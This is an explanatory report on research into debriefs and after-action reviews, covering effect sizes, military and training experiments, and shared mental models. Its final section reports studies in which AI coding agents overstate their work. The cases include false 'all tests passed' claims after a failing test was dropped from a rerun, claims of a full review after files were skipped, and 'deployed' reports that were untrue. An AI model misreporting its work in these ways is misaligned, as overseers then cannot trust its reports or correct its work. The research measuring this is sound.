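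The evidence that these meetings improve results is thin. About a quarter of the managers in Williams's survey worked in information technology, and he found few links between respondents' industries and their answers, so software teams did not stand out in 2006. Good logs and short cycles may have helped them since then. Companies could test whether their reviews work by tracking whether the same faults recur, but only 42 respondents said that their organisation measured this, and they gave little indication of how.

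## How much do debriefs improve performance?

In controlled studies, people who debrief do better afterward than people who do not, by about half to three-quarters of a standard deviation on average. That range comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Most of the pooled studies took place in training, where participants could soon try the same kind of task again. Researchers know much less about debriefs in ordinary work, or about how long the gains last.

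### Pooling the studies

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli published the earlier meta-analysis in 2013. They included only studies that met their four-part definition of a debrief and measured performance before and after it. Their search found 1,561 references, and 31 studies qualified. These contained 46 separate samples and 2,136 units, where a unit is either a person or a whole team. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, and participants typically had about three.

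Tannenbaum and Cerasoli calculated an effect size (d) for each study. Suppose the average test score is 70 points for soldiers who debrief and 65 for soldiers who don't. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. The average effect size across all 46 samples was 0.67.

Three studies had far larger effects than the rest, at 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. If test scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 4.71 means that the average person who debriefed would beat all but about one in 800,000 of those who did not. It is hard to believe that a short conversation did that. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the three studies' methods to explain the results, so they kept them in the main estimate but also reported an average of 0.54 without them. The lower figure is safer to rely on, because the three studies supplied only about 5% of the units yet raised the average by almost a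 quarter.

### What "25%" means

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli wrote in summary that debriefs improve effectiveness by about 25%, and others have repeated the number. For example, *Debriefs*, an article on how teams learn from their work, says that well-conducted debriefs can improve team effectiveness by 25%. Most people would take this to mean a team that used to assemble 100 machines will now assemble 125.

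The number is actually a shift in percentile, and the effect size produces it in three steps:

1. The average person in the comparison group is at the 50th percentile, ahead of half the group.
2. The average person who debriefed scores 0.67 standard deviations higher.
3. On a bell curve, about 75% of people score below that point, so the average person who debriefed would be at about the 75th percentile of the comparison group.

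The 25% is the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile. The same calculation gives the other percentages in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's tables, although they label the column as the percentage increase in performance. An effect of 0.54 moves an average performer to about the 71st percentile.

For a given effect size, the percentage gain in output depends on how widely performance varies relative to the average. Suppose the workers on a production line average 200 parts a shift, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect of 0.67 standard deviations would add 6.7 parts, or about 3%. If sales staff average 20 contracts a year, also with a standard deviation of 10, the same effect would add 6.7 contracts, or about a third. Output would rise by 25% only if the standard deviation were about 37% of the average.

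An 18-minute debrief takes up almost 4% of an eight-hour shift, so a production line that debriefed every day to gain 3% in output would lose slightly more than it gained. To come out ahead, it would have to debrief less often or keep improving from one debrief to the next.

### Which debriefs work best?

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also compared different kinds of debrief. The table gives their main comparisons with and without the three extreme studies.

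| Kind of debrief | Samples | Effect size, all samples | Effect size, without the three extreme studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team debrief, judged by the team's performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief, judged by individuals' performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highly structured | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
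| With video or similar aids | 33 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Without such aids | 6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| After a simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| After real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The effect was 1.20 for teams that debriefed together and were then judged as teams, but two of the three extreme studies are among these ten samples. Without them the effect falls to 0.55, almost the same as the average for all debriefs, and the gap between the first two rows shrinks from 0.79 to 0.14. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had predicted a larger effect for these teams, since a team that spends its debrief on coordination should improve most at coordinating, and testing each member separately might miss that.

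The evidence on facilitators is even weaker. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli wrote that debriefs with a facilitator were about three times as effective as those without, but their estimate for debriefs without one rests on two samples totaling 53 units, which they acknowledged was too few to settle the matter. Excluding the extreme studies almost eliminates the apparent advantage of highly structured debriefs and makes debriefs with video look slightly worse than those without.

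Even with larger samples, these comparisons would be between studies that differed in many ways. A research team that can afford a trained facilitator may also have a better simulator or a more carefully designed task. The evidence that debriefs generally improve performance is stronger. After excluding the extreme studies, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli estimated that 80% of true effects would lie between 0.35 and 0.73, so most debriefs of the kind they studied should help at least somewhat.

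### A larger meta-analysis

Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. They found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which would move an average performer to about the 79th percentile.

Keiser and Arthur counted other outcomes besides performance, so their result does not show that debriefs improve performance more than Tannenbaum and Cerasoli thought. Paul (2021), in *Umbrella Summary*, a digest of research for child welfare agencies, lists the outcomes as attitudes (such as satisfaction and confidence), knowledge, processes (such as communication and leadership) and task performance. A team may become more confident after a debrief without doing the job any better.

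Keiser and Arthur point out that 0.79 is larger than some of the largest effects that Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (2003) reported for particular training methods. That earlier meta-analysis put the effect of training in organisations at about 0.60 to 0.63. On the more cautious estimate of 0.54, debriefing looks about as effective as other training, or slightly less so. It is also cheap, and trainers normally add it to an exercise rather than replace the exercise with it.

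Both meta-analyses support aiming a debrief at whoever is supposed to improve, whether the team or the individual. They conflict on much of the other advice trainers might want.

| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) | Keiser and Arthur (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Seems to help, but very few debriefs lacked one | Depends on the rest of the debrief; self-led debriefs did best when aimed at a team or combined with objective records |
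| Structure | May help, but evidence inconclusive | More structure helps in the military; makes little difference in healthcare |
| Recordings | No meaningful difference | Objective records consistently help |

The findings on facilitators barely conflict, since Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had only two samples without one. Paul adds that individuals, unlike teams, did better when an expert led the debrief. That makes sense, because team members can correct one another's accounts and a person alone has no one to do so. Facilitators can also get in the way, as those at Fort Polk did when they answered their own questions.

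A team that debriefs by itself may still need guidance. The pairs who did so in the Copenhagen trial of virtual reality training had a script to follow. The findings are also compatible with the Army's preference for outside facilitators, which matters most in larger units, because the teams in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies averaged about five people.

The disagreement over recordings may come from how the researchers sorted the studies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli asked whether a debrief used electronic audio, video or computer feedback. Keiser and Arthur asked whether it used objective information about what had happened, which according to Paul could include documents. A video may lack facts a group needs, such as the depth of chest compressions. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covers 91 studies and shows that technology is common in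 debriefs but mostly a side issue for researchers. It offers trainers little guidance on using recordings well.

Paul tells child welfare agencies that structure does not matter, but this leaves out Keiser and Arthur's finding for the military. Soldiers may gain more from structure because they have exact standards to work through, or because military studies differ from medical ones in some other way. Nobody has shown whether child welfare teams are more like military or medical teams in this respect.

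Keiser and Arthur conclude that the features of a debrief work in combination, so whether a facilitator helps depends on the other features. They may be right, but that makes firm advice much harder to give, because sorting 61 studies by just four yes-or-no features would create 16 groups averaging fewer than four studies each. A few unusual studies could then change the advice, as they did in 2013.

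Keiser and Arthur (2022), in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics*, followed this up by examining which characteristics of the task and the training make a debrief more or less effective. This is useful because managers usually have more control over how they run a debrief than over the kind of work their team does, and they need to know whether that work suits debriefing.

### Reviewing successes as well as failures

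An experiment can isolate one feature of a debrief by changing it for some participants and not others. In *After-event reviews*, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi did this with two companies of an elite Israeli army unit on a navigation course. In each exercise, soldiers memorised a route and then walked it alone, trying to reach about five points quickly without looking at a map. Their scores depended almost entirely on how many points they found and how fast they went.

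After every exercise, each soldier spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with a commander. These reviews normally covered only what had gone wrong. In the second week of the course, one company continued this way, while commanders in the other also asked about the decisions that had led to success. The reviews took about the same time in both companies. Over three increasingly difficult exercises, the average score rose from 46 to 76 in the company that discussed both successes and failures, and from 54 to 71 in the one that discussed only failures.

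Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure, and counted the causes they gave. At first, soldiers in both companies named about seven causes for a failure but about four for a success. After a week of the new reviews, soldiers in the first company named about seven causes for a success as well, while soldiers in the second, who still discussed only failures, continued to name about four. When the second company switched to the new method in its last week of training, its soldiers also named about seven.

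Army groups often struggle to decide what to sustain, but these soldiers had more to say about their successes when asked about them. The interviews do not show that they named the right causes, since a soldier can give several reasons for a success that was mostly luck.

The difference in scores is less certain than it looks. It was on the border of statistical significance, and the company that improved more had started lower, so it had more room to improve. The researchers could not assign soldiers individually, so any difference between the two companies, such as better commanders, might have affected the result. Davidi, who knew what the study was meant to test, sat in on every review. The army also refused to let any soldiers go without reviews, so the experiment can't show how much the reviews contributed.

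Still, asking about successes took no extra time, and the soldiers who did it learned at least as fast as those who did not, so a unit risks little by trying it.

### Recordings, memory and other people's reviews

Villado and Arthur (2013), in *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, tested whether a recording makes a review more useful than memory alone. They trained 188 people on a complex task in teams of four. They assigned some teams to review a recording of what they had just done, others to review it from memory, and the rest to have no review.

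Teams that held reviews performed better than those that did not. They were also more confident, communicated more openly and were more cohesive, though they knew no more facts about the task. Teams that used a recording in their reviews did not differ significantly on any of these measures from teams that reviewed without one.

The experiment had 47 teams, or about 16 in each condition if they were divided evenly. With groups that small, a study will usually miss any difference much smaller than a full standard deviation, so recordings could have given a moderate advantage that went undetected. Arthur later found, with Keiser, that objective records do help when the results of many studies are combined.

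The setting also matters, because each team reviewed a task it had just finished and in which all its members had taken part. If the late platoon and the exposed one had spent a day out of sight of each other, they would have much more trouble agreeing on events from memory. Villado and Arthur's result is most useful to small teams without equipment, which can still hold a worthwhile review.

In *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance*, Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues (2010) tested whether people need to review their own performance at all. They had 112 students at Tel Aviv University play a business game twice, with 15 minutes each time to win as much of a simulated beer market as possible. Between the two games, about a third of the students, chosen at random, reviewed their decisions with an instructor. Another third watched a film of somebody else reviewing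 the same game, and the rest took a break.

Students in both review groups improved significantly more than those who took a break. The personal review group improved slightly more than the film group, but the difference was not significant. The personal review worked better for students who were confident to begin with, while the film helped regardless of confidence. Less confident students may find it easier to learn from a film because they have no mistakes of their own to defend.

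By Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's definition, watching the film is not a debrief, because the viewers do not work anything out about their own performance. If it helps almost as much, part of the benefit of a debrief may come from just hearing useful ideas about the task. That would help organisations pass lessons to people who were not there, which the Army and BP both found difficult. But the students all played the same game under the same conditions, so their mistakes were likely to be similar. A film of another squad's review would be less useful to a squad that had made a different mistake.

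The students who took a break may also have spent those minutes thinking about something else. The other two groups improved more, but we can't tell whether they would have done as well by playing another practice game.

### Do the gains last?

Most studies test people soon after a debrief, but organisations need the lessons to last, particularly for rare events such as fires. For *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues therefore trained students in Chile on a computer game about escaping from a burning office building and tested them again about 12 weeks later.

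Players scored points for getting out quickly and unhurt, and for actions such as sounding the alarm and closing doors. Everyone played once to set a starting score, then four more times. After each of the four, half of the students met in pairs for a ten-minute review, in which a facilitator asked what they had intended, what had happened, what had helped or hindered them, and what they would do next. The other students read literary passages and answered questions about them. Of the 96 students who began, 84 came back to play four more games, now set in a hotel.

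| Average score | With reviews (44 students) | Without reviews (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| First game, before any review | 939 | 760 |
| Last game of training | 1,407 | 1,293 |
| First game after about 12 weeks | 1,301 | 1,271 |
| Fourth game after about 12 weeks | 1,527 | 1,440 |

The students who held reviews lost more of their skill over the break and regained it faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The reviews did not significantly speed up learning during training either. The students who held them scored higher throughout, but they had started higher, and the others gained slightly more over the five games. Because the reviews produced hardly any benefit during training, the experiment is a poor test of whether their benefits last.

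Muñoz and colleagues suggest one reason why. After each game, students in both groups filled in a short questionnaire, rating statements such as "I have a clear objective for the next session". This may have prompted the students without reviews to reflect too. The game also displayed the score at the end, so everyone had some feedback. The study did not include a group without the questionnaire, so it could not test whether a few questions can provide much of the benefit of a ten-minute meeting.

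The break may also have been too short. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop practising take about six and a half months to lose half of what they gained on tasks where accuracy matters, and about 13 months where speed matters. At those rates, people would lose roughly a fifth of a standard deviation over 12 weeks without practice. Even if reviews prevented half of that loss, a study of 84 people would be very unlikely to detect the difference.

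Muñoz and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had isolated the lasting effect of a review. In that study, anaesthetists who debriefed after a single simulated crisis scored 3.5% higher six to nine months later, while a control group's scores had not changed. Muñoz and colleagues cite this as further evidence that reviews have little effect beyond initial training, but it could equally be read as evidence that one debrief produced a small gain that lasted for months.

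They recommend asking people to summarise the lessons at the end of each review and to recall them during the gap, because recalling something helps people remember it.

### How far can we trust the averages?

**Weak comparisons.** In 29 of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, the researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance. People usually improve with practice, so some of the gain in these samples may not come from the debrief. But the effects were slightly smaller than in the 17 samples with a separate control group (0.63 against 0.72), and about equal once the three extreme studies were removed, which suggests that practice doesn't explain much of the gain. Many studies also lacked random assignment, so some of the teams that debriefed might have done better anyway.

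The 17 samples compared a debrief with no treatment, so they show that discussing an exercise is better than doing nothing about it. A trainer may instead want to know whether soldiers learn more by working out the lessons themselves than by listening to a competent critique. The Army gave up critiques partly because it believed they do, but these averages neither support nor contradict that belief.

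Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average effect of 1.07 when performance was judged subjectively and 0.58 when it was measured objectively, such as by a simulator score. Judges who know that a team has debriefed may expect it to improve, and people who rate themselves may want to feel that the time was well spent. In the fire experiment, students who held reviews reported a clearer understanding of what they had done and what to do next, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, but they learned the game no faster. The objective effect of 0.58 is also close to the 0.54 that remains when the extreme studies are excluded, which is another reason to prefer an estimate in that range.

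Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli looked for unpublished studies but could include only two, which had slightly larger effects than the published ones. They calculated that it would take 108 undiscovered samples with no effect to pull the average effect below 0.20, so debriefs almost certainly have some benefit. But 16 would be enough to pull it below 0.50, or three or four if we apply the same formula to the average without the extreme studies.

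*Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a student thesis, found no overall improvement in performance among psychology undergraduates who held reviews in their course groups for a semester, some online and some face to face. This is weak evidence against debriefs, because course grades depend on many things besides how well a group works together. The thesis would not have turned up in a search of journals.

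Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from real settings, and these contained 348 of the 2,136 units. Their average effect of 0.56 is encouraging, but six samples cannot represent the range of places where people now hold debriefs. Paul also notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training and calls for more research in workplaces.

Public health agencies hold after-action reviews of epidemics and other emergencies, but *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* reports no known systematic research on whether these reviews improve the response to the next emergency. The article argues that they probably help, citing Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 25% improvement and a survey of 67 fire crews. In the survey, members of crews that held reviews more often also felt that their crew took safety more seriously. The reviews may have caused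 this, or crews that already cared about safety may have held more of them.

An agency's review of an epidemic is also very different from most of these experiments, in which people discussed a short task for about 18 minutes and then tried it again, often the same day. The agency may spend months on its review, and many of the people who took part may have left by the next epidemic.

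## Do debriefs build shared understanding?

Debriefs probably build shared understanding, but few researchers have tested this. US Navy teams that held one kind of guided debrief came to see teamwork more as experts do, and teams whose members have similar and accurate ideas about their work tend to perform better. Studies that follow the same teams from a debrief, through a change in understanding, to better performance are hard to find.

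A team can improve after a debrief without its members understanding one another any better, so better performance alone does not show that debriefs build shared understanding. People improve with practice. Each member may also pick up useful ideas separately, as the students in Tel Aviv did from a film of somebody else's review, or try harder because colleagues will see the recording. Reviews can also make teams more confident and cohesive, as Villado and Arthur found, and either change might improve performance by itself.

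In their meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli left it to future research to determine whether debriefs work by building shared mental models, improving how teams work together or making them more confident. Reiter-Palmon, Leone and colleagues (2020) likewise write in *Fostering Effective Debriefs* that researchers have not explored what happens between reflecting on an event, planning a change and acting on it.

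### How researchers measure a shared mental model

Researchers usually infer a person's mental model from how closely they think certain ideas are related. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, used this method with 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces. Each soldier read 14 statements about the team's tasks and equipment, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks", and rated how closely each pair was related, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). That made 91 pairs, and the soldiers then rated another 91 about how team members work together.

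As a smaller example, suppose the leader of the late tank platoon and one of its gunners rate four ideas about their part in the battle. The officer who wrote the plan serves as the expert and rates the same ideas.

| Pair of ideas | Platoon leader | Gunner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the point on the map; doing the job well | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reaching the point on the map; seeing the open ground | 2 | 1 | 5 |
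| Reaching the point on the map; protecting the other platoon | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Seeing the open ground; doing the job well | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Protecting the other platoon; doing the job well | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Seeing the open ground; protecting the other platoon | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The leader and the gunner differ by only 0.7 points on average, so they share a mental model, but each differs from the expert by an average of 3.8 points. Both think their job is to reach a point on the map. They would predict each other's actions well and drive there together without confusion, then perhaps stop where they could not see the other platoon cross.

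Researchers therefore measure similarity, which is how well team members' models match one another, separately from accuracy, which is how well they match an expert's. Suppose a driver in the platoon had understood the plan and gave the same ratings as the expert. Including the driver would make the platoon's models less similar but more accurate on average. If the driver and the leader came to agree during a review, their models would become more similar, but this would help the platoon do its job only if the leader had adopted the driver's understanding.

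Researchers usually use a program called Pathfinder to turn each person's ratings into a network that links the most closely related ideas, then measure how much the networks overlap. Lim and Klein used three army captains as experts and averaged their ratings. The captains' networks had an average similarity of 0.71 for tasks and 0.59 for teamwork, where 1 means identical. An "accurate" model is therefore one that is close to the average of experts who somewhat disagree with each other.

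Other researchers ask people to sort cards into groups, arrange a team's actions on a map, or say how strongly they agree with statements about the task. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 teams to see whether the method matters. Shared models predicted performance however researchers measured them, but only methods that captured how people organise their knowledge predicted how well teams worked together. Agreement scales do not capture this. They would be the easiest measure to hand out after a debrief, but the platoon leader and the gunner would probably both agree strongly with "We all understand the plan" even if they understood it differently.

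### Do teams with shared models perform better?

In an early and influential experiment, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), Mathieu, Goodwin and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions on a computer flight-combat simulator. Each student separately rated how closely ideas about the task and the team were related to one another. Pairs with more similar mental models later coordinated and communicated better, and pairs that did so performed better. This better teamwork fully accounted for the link between similar mental models and performance, as we would expect if shared understanding helps people anticipate each other.

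DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus then combined 65 studies of 3,738 teams in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010). Team performance had a correlation of 0.30 with similarity, 0.34 with accuracy and 0.32 with both together. The combined correlation would account for about a tenth of the differences in performance between teams. It was 0.26 when researchers measured performance objectively and 0.42 when people judged it, perhaps because judges are impressed by teams that seem to agree.

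They also looked at teams whose members know different things but know who knows what. Knowing who knows what correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.44. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the analysis with newer studies in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. They found that shared knowledge had become the better predictor of performance, while knowing who knows what remained the better predictor of how well teams worked together. The members of a tank company need both, because a driver does not have to know how to plan covering fire but does have to know which platoon is providing it.

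Similar and accurate mental models had a correlation with performance of only 0.25 in teams that must coordinate physical actions quickly, such as combat units, against 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions and 0.52 in project teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted that the models would matter most to the first group. Combat units have held more after-action reviews than anyone else, but shared understanding may explain less of the benefit there than the Army supposes. *Conditioning team cognition*, a later meta-analysis, concludes that shared understanding matters most where a team's membership, leadership, structure and technology give the team little other help.

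All these figures are correlations, and a team might develop similar ideas because it is performing well. Lim and Klein's study partly guards against this, because the army had assigned soldiers to teams at random and the researchers measured the soldiers' models three weeks before assessors tested the teams on six military tasks. Similarity and accuracy both predicted the results. Even so, working well together during ten weeks of training might have led some teams both to form similar models and to score well. To find out whether shared models cause good performance, researchers have to change the models, and a debrief is one way to try.

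### Guided team self-correction

The psychologist Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues developed a debrief intended to change how a team understands teamwork. They call the method guided team self-correction, and the Navy's version of it Team Dimensional Training. According to *Debriefs*, it focuses on four dimensions of teamwork and runs from a briefing before the exercise to a discussion afterward. In outline, it works like this:

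1. Experts describe what good teams do, and the researchers sort the behaviour into a small number of dimensions. This is the expert model.
2. Before an exercise, the team leader explains the dimensions and the team sets goals.
3. During the exercise, the leader and any instructors note examples of each dimension, both good and bad.
4. Afterward, the team discusses one dimension at a time. Members offer their own examples before the leader adds any.
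5. The team agrees on what to do differently, and this becomes part of the next briefing.

The tank company could use the same four dimensions to discuss the loss of its platoon. The examples here are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | What a member might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | Passing on what others need before they ask | "We knew we were running late and didn't tell anyone." |
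| Communication delivery | Making messages clear, complete and brief | "We reported that we were 'moving up', and they thought we were nearly there." |
| Supporting behaviour | Noticing when others need help or have made a mistake | "We couldn't see anyone on the hill, but we didn't ask." |
| Leadership | Giving guidance and saying what matters most | "Nobody told us that the crossing depended on us." |

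In a chronological review, a company might come across these failures at four different moments and treat each as a separate problem. Grouping them by dimension makes it easier to notice a habit, such as waiting to be asked for information, that will cause different trouble in the next battle. But a company that does not yet know why its platoon was destroyed has to reconstruct the battle first, which is easier to do chronologically.

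*Guided team self-correction* (Smith-Jentsch, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 2008) compared the guided method with the usual debriefs of US Navy command and control teams, which were chronological and involved members less. In a study of 25 teams, those that used the guided method developed more accurate mental models of teamwork. In a second study of 13 teams, those that used it worked together better and got better results.

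This is the most direct evidence that the design of a debrief affects what a team understands, but it has three weaknesses. The researchers measured mental models in one study and results in the other, so they did not show that the teams whose understanding improved also did better. The two kinds of debrief also differed in several ways at once, so the benefit might have come from the extra participation rather than the expert model. Finally, the researchers scored a team's model as accurate if it resembled an expert's, and they built the guided debriefs around an expert's model, so teams that had just spent their debriefs talking in those terms had an advantage on the test.

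The result for performance is implausibly large. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli calculated an effect size of 3.81 for this research, one of the three extreme results in their 2013 meta-analysis. If performance followed a bell curve, the average team using the guided method would beat all but about one in 14,000 of the others. The sample sizes in their tables suggest that this figure comes from the study of 13 teams, which would leave six or seven in each group. With so few teams, a few very good or very bad performances could change the effect size greatly. The other teams also held debriefs, so the figure does not show how much better a debrief is than none. Tannenbaum was an author of both the Navy research and the meta-analysis.

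Other methods can also change how people think about teamwork. In 2001 research that York University quotes, Smith-Jentsch and colleagues gave trainees an hour of computer-based training designed to bring their mental models closer to the experts'. Afterward, the trainees were more consistent in how they sorted cards describing teamwork. Tesler, Mohammed and colleagues report in *Mirror, Mirror* that telling teams planned stories was also effective. An organisation that only wants its teams to share a vocabulary might not need debriefs.

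### Flight controllers and infantry squads

Researchers later applied the method in other settings. *Decision Making Training in the Mission Operations Directorate* describes how new flight controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center learn team skills in classrooms and then practise them in simulations with a full team. Smith-Jentsch and colleagues compared Team Dimensional Training there with chronological debriefing, using data from 76 flight controllers and coded transcripts of 69 debriefings. The controllers thought people could speak more openly in the Team Dimensional Training debriefs, and the transcripts showed that teams reflected more deeply in them.

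The researchers had expected this because a chronological debrief draws attention to results and can set team members against one another. A group that goes through events in order eventually reaches the failure and the person who was on duty at the time. A discussion of how the team passes on information gives everyone something to admit. If this explanation is right, changing how the discussion is organized could make people more candid without any change in the leader or the ground rules.

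The study was only a quasi-experiment, and neither result measures shared understanding. Controllers could talk openly and think hard about a simulation and still leave with different ideas about who should have spoken up.

*A Team Training Field Research Study* (Johnston, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) combined the Navy's method with the Army's review. In the study, 72 men from eight US infantry squads trained to treat casualties under fire. In the standard review, a platoon leader guided a discussion of tactics for about 40 minutes. In the combined review, the tactical discussion took 20 minutes, and the squad used maps and a replay to reconstruct events. Specialists then led a discussion of casualty care, reading the surroundings, teamwork and coping with stress, and asked the squad what had prompted good and bad teamwork.

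Squads in a new training programme that included after-action reviews did better than other squads on measures of learning, shared cognition and performance. But they trained for three and a half days, with lessons and simulations, while the other squads trained for one, and the researchers could not assign squads at random. The programme as a whole may well have worked, but we cannot tell how much the reviews contributed.

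### The missing test of intent

An army wants shared understanding to produce good teamwork, but also to help subordinates act on their commander's intent. Most of the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment did not do this as expected. Reviews might help, but none of the research on guided self-correction tested this, and no published study of after-action reviews appears to have either.

The closest research is on preparation before a mission. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) studied how leaders' briefings and teamwork training affected teams facing unfamiliar conditions in a simulated tank battle. Lim and Klein reported that teams with more accurate mental models performed better. This is encouraging for teams that need to adapt, but it does not show what a review adds.

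A suitable experiment could build on Shattuck's. Researchers would randomly assign units either to hold reviews after a series of exercises or to spend the same time on further practice or listening to a critique. Every unit would then receive an order for a new operation. Once the subordinates had briefed their plans back, the researchers would give them a report that the situation had changed and ask what they would do and why. The commander would already have written down the response he or she wanted.

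The operation would have to be unlike the ones the units had reviewed, because otherwise subordinates could simply repeat an answer they had heard. Judges who did not know which units had held reviews would compare the subordinates' responses with the commander's. They would also need the subordinates' reasons, because someone can misread the situation and still make the right decision. Other experts would have to judge whether the commander's response was sensible, because a unit that has learned to share its commander's mistakes also has a shared mental model, like the platoon leader and the gunner.

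If the units that held reviews did better, the subordinates might have become better at interpreting orders, or the commander might have learned to write clearer ones. Researchers could separate these explanations by also giving every unit an order that its commander wrote before the exercises began. They could then test each unit under a commander it had never worked with. If the advantage disappeared, the reviews had taught subordinates one person's preferences, and the unit would lose the benefit when that person moved to another post.

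The experiment would have to be much larger than Shattuck's. If 34% of responses match without reviews, the same share as in that experiment, researchers would need roughly 150 responses in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They could recruit fewer people by having each subordinate respond to several changed situations, but responses from the same person or battalion tend to be alike, so they would then need more responses in each group. Platoons on a simulator would be cheaper to test than battalions and could try many more situations in a day.

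## How reliable is an AI agent's report on its own work?

AI agents often report more success than they have achieved. In a random sample of reports on real coding work, 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. This matters in a review because a principal who did not watch the work usually starts from the agent's account of it. Software can catch most of these claims by checking the report against a log of the agent's actions, although logs can mislead too.

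### What an agent hands back

An agent that finishes a task usually hands back a result, such as a changed program, and a written summary. The software running it also logs the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the output it received. People rarely follow every action, so the summary is often their main source of information about the work.

Suppose an online shop's checkout page applies each discount code twice. The owner asks an agent to fix the fault, run the shop's 38 automated tests and make sure that refunds still work. The agent corrects the code and 37 tests pass, but the refund test fails because it cannot reach the payment company's server. The agent then reruns only the other 37, and they all pass. The table shows four summaries the agent might write.

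| Summary | Accuracy | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| "37 of 38 tests passed. I couldn't check refunds because the payment server didn't respond." | Accurate | The same events |
| "I fixed the discount fault, and 37 tests passed." | Incomplete | The refund test failed, and the agent left it out of the second run |
| "I fixed the discount fault. All 38 tests passed, including refunds." | False | The refund test never passed |
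| "Discount codes now apply once on every order." | Unsupported | The tests tried only orders with a single code |

The incomplete summary contains no false statement, but the owner would probably assume from it that refunds work. Anyone who compared the tests in the log with the request would see the gap. The log would also directly contradict the false summary. But it would show only that the agent had no basis for claiming that codes now apply once on every order, not whether they do, so the owner would have to try an order with two codes.

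### How often agents overstate their work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the records of the work. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports, and 100 of those had more than one.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were mistaken after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 4% misreported the agent's actions, for example by claiming a change it had not made. In one overstated report, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but had sent it to the wrong copy of the project. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. Users had noticed a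 problem in all these cases, so the sample may leave out the mistakes that are hardest to spot.

Controlled tests can catch errors that users miss. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. The researchers had planted defects in the files and kept each collection small enough for every model to take in. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 attempts.

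| What the agent did | Attempts | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading about how much the agent had read. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of them were checking mathematical proofs, where the defects were hard to find. But their readers would at least know to look again. In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, the more capable ones were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

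Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. The 80% is also a share of incomplete reviews, while the 37% that Yang and colleagues found is a share of all the reports they sampled. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers failures that users described, and in 10.3% of those the agent had misreported its own actions.

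AI companies acknowledge the problem in their "system cards", the documents that describe a model's tests and known faults. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also warns that Claude Opus 5 can pass on unchecked claims from other agents it has put to work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

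Agents also oversell their research. In a test described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing each and asked them to invent a way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

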